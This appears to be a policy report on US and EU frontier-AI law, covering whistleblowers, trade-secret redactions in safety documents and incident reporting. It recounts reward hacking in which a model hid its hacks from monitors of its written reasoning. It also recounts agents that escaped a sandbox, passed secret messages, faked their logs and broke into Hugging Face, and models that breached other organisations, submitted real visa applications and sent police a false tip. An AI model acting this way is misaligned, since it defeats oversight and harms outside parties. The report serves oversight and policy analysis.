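Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. Some of the information at issue reportedly concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which could well be a trade secret. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations. If Bullock is right, OpenAI could lawfully have fired the researchers even if everything they shared was about safety. Employees who work with outside evaluators need written terms specifying what they may share.

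### One test result under each law

Suppose an engineer in California learns that an unreleased model can guide a novice through most of the work of making a dangerous virus. The company has broken no law. The test report also describes a new method for drawing out a model's hidden abilities, which competitors would like to copy.

The engineer can normally tell a manager without breaching the NDA. Whether the engineer can report outside the company depends on their job. If it includes assessing such risks, SB 53 probably allows a report to the attorney general or a federal authority, because the virus could kill more than 50 people, and the NDA can't prevent that report. SB 53 doesn't protect an engineer who maintains the company's servers. California's general whistleblower law wouldn't help that engineer either, because it covers reports of illegal conduct and doesn't apply to action employers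 take over trade secrets. In New York or Illinois, both engineers could tell the state about a substantial and specific danger, though in New York they would usually have to try to alert a supervisor first.

The federal immunity doesn't apply, because the engineer doesn't suspect a violation of law. Handing over the whole report could therefore lead to a trade secret claim, although a company that sued over a disclosure protected by SB 53 might itself be retaliating illegally. The engineer would be safer reporting what the model can do and leaving out the method, which is more clearly a trade secret. Rule 21F-17 would matter only if the company might have broken securities law, perhaps by telling investors that its models had no such ability.

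For an engineer in Europe, legal protection depends on how the company responds to the result. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. If the company ignored the result, the engineer could report a suspected breach to the AI Office and be protected by the Whistleblower Directive. If the company was handling the risk properly, there would be no breach to report. To use Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive as a defence, the engineer would then have to persuade a judge that the secrecy was misconduct or that another of the article's exceptions applied.

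The federal bill would protect the engineer's report to the government regardless of the engineer's job, as long as the danger was substantial and specific. It would not protect the engineer for giving the test report to a journalist.

### The employers' case for limits

Employers have good reasons to limit what staff may disclose. If employees could publish anything they found alarming, a developer would probably let fewer of them see test results, and then fewer people would notice a hazard. An employee may also have incomplete information, such as knowing about a dangerous result but not about the safeguard that another team has built.

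Theft is also a serious worry. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected a leak of model designs, and that the firings followed the arrest of an engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. A company can't easily tell a concerned researcher from a spy if both send files to outsiders through disappearing messages. Bullock thinks the law probably should not protect disclosures to private groups. Such groups may have no legal duty to keep a secret, whereas officials usually do.

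These arguments justify limiting who receives a secret, but they don't justify limiting SB 53's protections to safety staff or the federal immunity to reports of illegal acts. A regulator can keep a method confidential no matter who reports it. Even advocates for whistleblowers accept much of the employers' case. Wilson and colleagues, for example, would let AI workers give trade secrets to oversight bodies but not publish them.

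The remaining disagreement is over what employees may do when the government doesn't act. This is a real possibility because, as Wilson and colleagues note, agencies have few qualified technical staff. American legislators could adapt the European deadline and let an employee publish a hazard if the regulator has not responded within three months. The protection could cover only the hazard, so that the company could still sue someone who published the method as well.

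## What frontier AI developers may redact from published safety documents

Employees would have less need to blow the whistle if their employers published dangerous test results. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to publish documents about catastrophic risks, but all three laws let them redact trade secrets. How much information the public loses depends on which parts of a safety test are actually trade secrets and whether anyone checks the redactions.

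### The parts of a safety test

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. It recruits 60 people without laboratory training and asks them to plan the work. Half use the model, half use internet searches, and biologists grade the plans. The developer has decided beforehand to add safeguards if the group with the model scores at least twice as high on average, and that group scores 2.3 times as high.

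The report on this test contains several kinds of information. The ratings below are rough judgements about this example.

| Part of the test report | Value to competitors | Value to outside reviewers | Risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result (2.3 times as high) | Low once the model is on sale | High | Low |
| Threshold (twice as high) | Low | High | Low |
| Test method | High if it is new | High | Low to moderate |
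| Exact prompts and tools | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Training details | High | Low, with one exception | Low to moderate |
| Safeguards | Moderate | High in outline | High in detail |

The developer can usually publish the result of a capability test and the threshold without revealing how to build the model. Reviewers need both, because a score of 2.3 means little unless they know the developer had set the limit at 2. A rival would learn how capable the model is, which might be useful before release, but after release the rival can run its own tests.

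The conflict is mostly about the test method. The developer would lose little by publishing the routine parts, such as the number of participants and how the biologists graded the plans. But testers also have to get the model to do its best, which they call elicitation. A weak attempt makes a model look safer than it is, so reviewers want to know how hard the testers tried. A new elicitation technique might also help a rival improve its products, and it could then be a real trade secret. The developer could sometimes publish what the technique achieved (say, that it raised scores by a third compared with plain instructions) without explaining how it works. Reviewers would have to take that figure on trust, but they would know more than if the developer had said nothing.

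The exact prompts are sensitive mainly because someone trying to make the virus could copy them. This would be true even if the developer had no competitors, so the developer should give security as its reason for redacting them and let vetted experts read them. Much the same applies to safeguards: the developer can tell the public that a filter blocks questions about viruses, and how often it failed in tests, without revealing how to get past it.

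The training details would be the most valuable to competitors and are the least necessary for reviewing this test. However, reviewers need to know whether the training data included the test material, which could distort the result. The developer can disclose this without describing the rest of its data.

### What the three states require

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large frontier developer is a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It must publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from its models. The framework has to cover ten topics. They include:

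- the thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- the safeguards that follow when a model crosses one
- the use of outside assessors
- the risks from the company's own internal use of its models

The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else the developer did to follow its framework. Developers may include all this in the longer technical document, often called a system card or model card, that many already publish with a new model.

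New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). After the governor signed an earlier version in December 2025, legislators replaced much of its text with language from California's law (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The amending bill requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic (New York State Senate, 2026), whereas California's law requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it, a difference that could matter.

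Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's list of topics but delays the framework until 2028. From then on, a large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies.

The redaction clause is almost identical in all three laws. A developer may make redactions "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. In the published version it must describe "the character and justification of the redaction", as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

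This duty is light, and a developer could probably satisfy it with a line such as "description of elicitation technique removed to protect a trade secret". An AI developer doesn't have to claim probable competitive harm or certify its reasons, as a chemical company must when it withholds a substance's name from the public.

### Information that needs no redaction

The American Enterprise Institute is a think tank that generally favours light regulation. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) treats mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The pace of change is a good reason not to write a particular test into law. But if the law lets developers decide how much to explain, they can explain very little.

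California's legislators removed requirements to disclose testing details during negotiations over SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law still requires developers to publish summaries. In the virus example, the developer could report that novices with the model scored 2.3 times as high without mentioning elicitation. Because this omission would not be a redaction, the developer would not have to mark or justify it, and the five-year rule for redacted information would not apply.

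Readers are much less likely to notice a subject missing from a summary than a blacked-out paragraph, which they can ask about. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, Cheng (2026) noticed that Anthropic's published roadmap of some of its main safety goals contained no goal for alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. Anthropic may well have such goals internally, but it didn't have to explain why the roadmap left them out.

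All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This should apply to a developer that publishes a reassuring result and omits an alarming one from the same test, but would rarely apply to a vague description of how the developer ran the test.

### Who may read the full text

The Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning behind SB 53. The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. (One of the writers has since moved to the California office that receives reports under the law, and another to Anthropic.) Redactions are a weak point in this arrangement, because SB 53 names no official who may demand the unredacted text. California's attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per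 violation and could presumably obtain the text during a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect that a redaction was unnecessary.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 required developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The 2026 amendments dropped that duty, but they let the new state office that runs the law add publication requirements by regulation and consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The text doesn't specify whether the office could ask for unredacted versions, though requesting the redacted ones would add little because developers already publish them.

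Illinois law requires the developer to show its auditor unredacted versions of what it has published, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, take no notes and sign a confidentiality agreement. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the auditor's payment depend on the findings. The audit covers all of the developer's publication duties, including the redaction rules, so an auditor who finds a baseless trade secret claim should report it. State officials receive the audit report only after the developer has redacted it. The law also exempts unredacted audit reports the state holds from public records requests, although it gives officials no right to receive one.

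The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that such models could cause. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025. Those that sign the Code's safety chapter give the AI Office their full safety framework and a full report on each model, with redactions only where national security law requires them. They publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information and details whose disclosure would weaken their safeguards.

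Developers can hand over so much information because Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect the confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, and they must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. Article 78 makes an exception for disclosures that the Trade Secrets Directive permits, such as revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest.

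| Law or code | What the public gets | What the developer must explain about removals | Who gets the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework and model report, with redactions | Their character and justification | Nobody named |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, with a more detailed framework | The same | Nobody named |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same as California, plus a redacted audit report | The same | The auditor |
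| EU Code of Practice | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks | No public explanation required | The AI Office |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* also contrasts California's public reports with the EU's disclosures to regulators. For the virus test, an expert at the EU's AI Office could read about the elicitation technique and object that it was too weak, while the European public might learn only that the developer had tested for biological risks and what it concluded. The public in California is entitled to a summary of the assessment and its results, but no state official is guaranteed to see the full assessment.

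A state could easily allow redactions in published documents and still require the full versions for itself. A developer that has signed the Code already prepares a full report for the AI Office, so sending a copy to California would take little extra work. The greater risk is to security, since every additional copy could be stolen. California would also need to protect the document from public records requests. SB 53 protects incident reports and assessments of a developer's internal use of its models from these requests, but it doesn't mention unredacted frameworks.

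### Hattingh's two fixes

In September 2025, before any of these laws took effect, Hattingh examined the bills then pending in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan and found two weaknesses. A developer could lawfully hide a fact that was essential to safety if it really was a trade secret. It could also redact facts that were not trade secrets, because the bills had no process for testing a developer's claim that they were.

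To stop real trade secrets from hiding serious risks, Hattingh proposed that a law could forbid trade secret redactions where disclosure is "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about a catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. The developer could still redact for security reasons and keep secrets that readers don't need. Legislators could also list details that always stay secret, such as model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone could use to run a copy), and details that developers must always publish.

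This kind of rule has precedents. California's Public Resources Code already excludes certain health and safety data from trade secret protection. A proposed federal law would protect AI developers from some lawsuits if they published safety information, and would let them redact trade secrets only if these were "unrelated to the safety of the artificial intelligence product".

To deal with doubtful claims, Hattingh suggested that developers send their redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who would assess them. If a claim seemed weak, the developer could defend it at a hearing or offer another way of informing the public, and would then publish a revised document. Legislators could decide who has to prove what, and whether the attorney general must review every redaction or only some.

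None of the enacted laws makes an exception for information that the public needs or sets up a procedure for contesting a redaction. New York also dropped the official access that Hattingh had considered a modest safeguard. Illinois kept the independent audit, which neither of the earlier laws includes, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Hattingh doubted that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to judge ambiguous trade secret claims. The final Illinois text partly addresses this concern by requiring auditors to have experience with experts in frontier model safety. But knowing how to test a model doesn't qualify someone to judge whether a fact has economic value because competitors don't know it.

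Hattingh considers the public interest exception the more important fix, partly because developers would know early that they can't count on secrecy. The review procedure now looks more useful, because the enacted laws mostly require summaries. A developer that feared the exception could write a less detailed summary and have nothing to redact, but an official who could read the full text would at least see what the summary left out. Review by an official is also less likely to lead to a takings claim. But it wouldn't help a reader who needs a fact that the official agrees is secret. In the virus example, the attorney general might well accept that the elicitation technique is a trade secret, and outside biologists still couldn't judge the test.

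The choice may soon matter outside these states. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a possible federal bill is drawing on the core elements of the state laws. If Congress copied the redaction clause without any review, the same gap would exist nationwide.

### The developers' reply

Technology companies object to having to justify redactions at all. In *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued that it would be better not to require any disclosure of trade secrets, security information or other confidential material. It also opposed mandatory audits, which it expected to impose inflexible costs without improving safety.

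There is a case for letting the developer decide what to redact. Several harmless details can reveal a secret when a competitor combines them, and the developer is better placed than an official to notice. An official who wrongly orders publication can't undo the mistake. If the law required less disclosure, the developer would also avoid writing a full document and then going through it with lawyers.

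But the association's proposal would leave readers worse off than redaction does. A marked redaction shows that the information exists and gives a reason for withholding it, which others can later challenge. If the law does not require the information at all, the developer can leave it out whether it is a valuable secret or merely embarrassing. A competitor is also much less likely to piece a secret together when only an official or auditor reads the full text.

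The largest developers are less hostile than their trade groups. Particle News reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill, which includes audits, while trade groups warned that auditors could expose sensitive systems. The limits on copying and note-taking seem a reasonable response to that warning. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

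### What developers published in 2025 and 2026

None of the state laws requires anyone to count redactions. The EPA publishes how many confidentiality claims it approves and denies, but no state has to publish similar figures for AI developers. The best measurements so far cover what companies disclose in general.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of their training data to their models' effects on the economy. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41. Part of that fall may come from changes to the indicators and the addition of companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But some companies did disclose less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published how much computing power it used for training, but it no longer did so in 2025. Among companies scored in both years, OpenAI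 lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

Frontier AI developers generally published the results of tests for capabilities and risks, but often described their methods in too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Only some let outside evaluators examine a model before release. They were most secretive about training data and computing power, where competitors have the most to gain, but also about how people use their models and with what effects.

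No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Trade secrecy is a poor explanation for this gap, because a rival could do very little with the fact that a model had already seen a tenth of the questions. Companies may omit the overlap partly because customers would trust the scores less, and partly because it may be laborious to measure.

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, so a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses and probably has fewer secrets that the leading AI developers would want to copy. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. A legal duty to disclose could change that, but the index came out before SB 53 took effect,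 so it can't show whether the law has had that effect.

Google's disclosures in October 2026 are a better guide to what a leading developer can publish. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced the company's approach to its new model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate chapters on weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The chapters on misuse describe how somebody might use the model to do harm, assess the model against Google's capability thresholds and cover tests by outsiders. Google also published its conclusion that AI was not yet significantly speeding up its AI research from start to finish, although it was automating some parts. Rivals would be interested in that conclusion too, but Google evidently considered the competitive risk acceptable.

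The same report describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch misbehaviour.

According to Google's figures, which Cheng quotes, words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, but the characteristics of such hacking in its solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of its hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model went on mentioning its hacks about as often as before. Google took this as evidence that the penalty on the reasoning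 had caused the drop in mentions. A model under such a penalty can therefore appear to behave better when it has mainly stopped mentioning its hacks.

This is a useful warning to every developer that monitors its models' reasoning. A couple of small runs are enough to justify it, even if the exact percentages would differ elsewhere. Competitors can't learn how to build Gemini from the figures, though the figures may help them avoid the same mistake.

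Google probably could have kept quiet about the training mistake, and trade secret law had little to do with that. SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments for models that a developer releases, and this run wasn't part of one. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frontier AI frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing its law. For findings like Google's, that choice may matter more than the redaction clause. New York's new office has clearer authority, and could require developers to describe their test methods and report significant training errors, while letting them redact whatever they can show to be secret.

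## Who is told about AI incidents and who may read the reports

Google could choose whether to describe its training mistake because it harmed nobody outside the company. Even when OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers in July 2026, California officials concluded that the state's incident reporting law did not apply.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, it had turned off some of the safeguards that apply to customers. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access, but they got out, broke into Hugging Face and searched its systems for the answers to the test. They obtained some private data and credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets its users download.

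Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the break-in before OpenAI did. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack. Hugging Face had told law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing this quickly, since Hugging Face had not yet traced the attack to it.

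The announcement left a lot out. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions that week because the company was still investigating. On 28 July OpenAI added that the models had also entered four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts in other tests.

The public did not learn until late August that the trouble had started in May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training runs had found ways that month to exchange messages and reach the internet, although OpenAI had allowed neither. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team repaired the affected system without realising what the messages meant. OpenAI then resumed the tests, and the agents broke into Hugging Face within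 days.

OpenAI also let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the models' behavior. The groups found that about 1,200 agents had discovered the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. But the review covered only 26 June to 13 July, and the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

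The public therefore has independent evidence about the models but very little about the company. It still isn't clear who at OpenAI knew about the warning signs in May, or why the people who restarted the tests didn't hear about them. Members of Congress asked for records but got few. California's attorney general has announced an investigation, which could compel some answers.

### Whether California's law applied

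California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. It is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

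The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception category could apply. Shortly after OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined that category's conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found each of them uncertain.

The models had evaded OpenAI's restrictions, but in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide it. Mission Local reports that METR later found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. This looks a lot like deceiving a developer's monitoring.

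The breach probably meets the condition that the behaviour occur outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company.

**Materially increased catastrophic risk** is the hardest condition to meet, because the law sets a high bar for a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the breach was far below that bar, and pointed out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the risk somewhat. But SB 53 lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the ways a catastrophe could happen, and OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot".

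Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told legislators on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". His conclusion is defensible, but he reached it more than two weeks before OpenAI and METR published their findings, and the evidence of deception is stronger now. Arnold and Llerena see this as a flaw in the law. A developer often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or what its behaviour implies about future risk, until somebody has investigated, and reports are meant to prompt that investigation.

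Trade secrecy had little to do with this. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack and even extracts from the agents' written reasoning. The subjects it kept from the outside reviewers concerned its own conduct, so it more likely feared liability or embarrassment than competitors. OpenAI could decide how much to disclose mainly because the reporting duty is so narrow, and stricter redaction rules would have made no difference.

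### What the reporting laws require

| Law or code | Trigger | Deadline | Content | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Date, short description, why it qualifies, whether it involved internal use | Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour reports a suitable authority such as the police |
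| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | 72 hours | Little more than the date and a summary | The state office that runs the law |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incident, including serious cybersecurity breaches under the Code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Harm, chain of events, causes and response, with a final report later | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

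Illinois also requires only brief reports.

The breach would have been reportable in more places if reporting under these laws depended on what a model did rather than on the resulting damage. The EU's rules come closest to this. The AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, but the Code of Practice also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which developers must report within five days. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief of September 2026, notes that this may explain why OpenAI notified EU authorities about Hugging Face.

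The European Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' incidents. How far the AI Act applies to a company's internal tests is a difficult legal question. The Act excludes research and testing on a model before its release, except for testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI meant its test to stay in a sandbox, but the agents reached real servers, and one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already been released. It would be odd if a developer could avoid the duty to report because its containment failed during a test rather than after a product launch.

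Almost nobody outside government can read the reports. California's law exempts incident reports from public records requests, whether or not they contain a trade secret. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may share them with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, security or public safety. If the Hugging Face breach had been reportable, California might have had to wait until 4 August for a short statement that the public could not see. OpenAI's voluntary announcement came two weeks earlier and contained far more information.

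From 2027 California's office must produce an annual report of anonymised, combined information on the incidents it has reviewed. There are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one was involved in an incident. The larger problem is that the report covers only incidents that meet the definition. If the Hugging Face breach does not qualify, the first report may contain no incidents. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

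Arnold and Llerena accept some confidentiality but object to laws that also prevent a state from sharing what it learns. Some states restrict how officials may share companies' assessments of their internal use of AI, which are likely to contain the information most relevant to national security. An Illinois agency can do very little with evidence that an unreleased model is dangerous if it can't send that evidence to the federal government.

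### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review transcripts of its own hacking tests. It began on 23 July and within a day had found three cases in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews. Anthropic published a further report on cybersecurity incidents on 9 September.

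A month later the company disclosed more ordinary behaviour. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real visa application on the State Department's website and submitted that instead (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It did this once in May and 19 times in August. The department processed none of the applications. Police in Philadelphia say an Anthropic model also sent them a false tip about an unsolved murder.

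| Incident | When it happened | Company found it | Affected organisation told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July | 19–20 July | By 21 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |

The longest delays came before the companies discovered the incidents. Anthropic took roughly three months to find the earliest break-in and six more days to tell the public. It took more than four months to find the first visa application and at most a few more weeks to disclose it. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery, like California's, doesn't shorten the time it takes to discover an incident. Carmakers have a similar problem with crashes that their cars don't report to them. Developers need to monitor their tests as well as report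 what they find. OpenAI concluded that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) did not name the organisations involved in the October cases. Anthropic said the organisations had asked not to be named and that details could expose weaknesses in their systems. Both reasons are sensible, and neither involves Anthropic's own secrets. They should weaken once an organisation has fixed its website, but nothing obliges Anthropic to publish the missing details even then. Anthropic had briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. Readers learnt from the government that the State Department was involved.

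### Washington's demand for immediate disclosure

In late September, the White House set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, which the administration calls "super intelligence", or SI. On 9 October, after hearing from Anthropic, the task force told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed the full statement, which called notification "not optional" and warned that the government would not tolerate delay. The statement did not define an incident or name a penalty. The task force also mentioned a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, but it is unclear which law a company would break by not reporting an incident.

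A few days later the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for the reports. On 16 October three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which contains definitions that could help him. It lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

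The agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules, controls or security measures that limit its task or keep humans in charge. The definition includes incidents that affect no outsiders, but excludes actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one.

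This is a much better trigger than California's because it doesn't require an injury or a judgement about catastrophe. It easily covers the Hugging Face breach and probably covers the visa applications. It also seems to cover what OpenAI's internal team saw in late May, when agents were reaching the internet without permission. If so, a company following these practices would have had something to report about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

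The weak point of the definition is the word "significant". Agents regularly do small things they were not told to do, and the agencies have left a common scale of severity for future work. A developer that set its own threshold high could report very little, and the practices are voluntary anyway.

NIST announced on 2 November in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) that it planned to update its incident response guidelines and look further at how companies share information about incidents.

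The task force met again on 12 November, and accounts of the meeting differ. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that officials urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays Reuters, describes a discussion about getting banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. The difference matters because a bank reporting an attack is a victim, while a developer reporting its own agents may be responsible for the damage. Emergent, which sells software, is the weaker source, so it is too early to conclude that the administration has replaced its October threat with an offer of leniency.

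### What investors must be told

Companies that list on a stock exchange, as Anthropic filed to do in October 2026, take on another disclosure duty. Since 2023 the SEC has required listed companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and the company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. It must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business, but may leave out technical details that would hamper its response. The US attorney general can allow a delay if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety.

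The filing is public, which is an advantage over a confidential report to California. But the rule is meant to protect investors, and it defines an incident by the danger to the company's own systems and data. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and also broke into Hugging Face. Under this rule, a listed developer might have to disclose the damage to its own cluster, but the attack on the other company would count mainly if it hurt the developer financially, for example through lawsuits or lost customers. Twenty incomplete visa applications would almost certainly not be material to a company of Anthropic's size.

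Listed companies also must not mislead investors. If Anthropic tells investors that it contains its models securely during tests, it risks misleading them by leaving out a serious containment failure. The public might then learn about a hazard because shareholders needed to know, as happened when drug companies announced their rejection letters.

### Proposals for a wider duty

GovAI, a research group on AI policy, points out that the public learnt of the recent incidents from developers, victims, independent researchers and government evaluators. Its brief makes seven recommendations, and the Hugging Face breach illustrates most of them:

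- Developers should have to report near misses.
- The duty should cover incidents during training, testing and internal use. The model that led the attack was never meant for release.
- Sufficiently serious incidents and near misses should get an independent investigation, so that the developer can't decide which questions the reviewers ask.
- Investigators should be able to trace an agent to its developer more reliably. Hugging Face published its disclosure without knowing whose agents had attacked it.
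- The law should specify which data developers must keep.
- Governments should try out safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly.
- Developers should have to plan how to fix the failure, officials should check that they do, and other developers should hear the lessons.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to satisfy opponents, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

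Arnold and Llerena instead want developers to report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or a failure of safety or security. Since such a list will go out of date, they would let an agency revise it by regulation. They would also let officials investigate, because the important questions often become clear only after an incident. In July, for example, they wanted to know how hard the sandbox had been to escape and whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before. OpenAI answered the second question in August, but no reporting law required it to.

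They also suggest ways to keep the burden of reporting reasonable. A company dealing with an emergency could send a minimal notice and explain later, and less urgent incidents could go into periodic reports. Companies could anonymise and combine some of the information. Governments would promise to protect trade secrets in the reports but could still warn other firms about a flaw that affected them. The EU could also share reports with the United States, since the AI Act allows this under a confidentiality agreement.

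Developers' proposals are narrower. OpenAI wants California's law to cover "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This would cover the Hugging Face breach, but probably not the false tip to the police or the visa applications, because anyone can submit a visa form.

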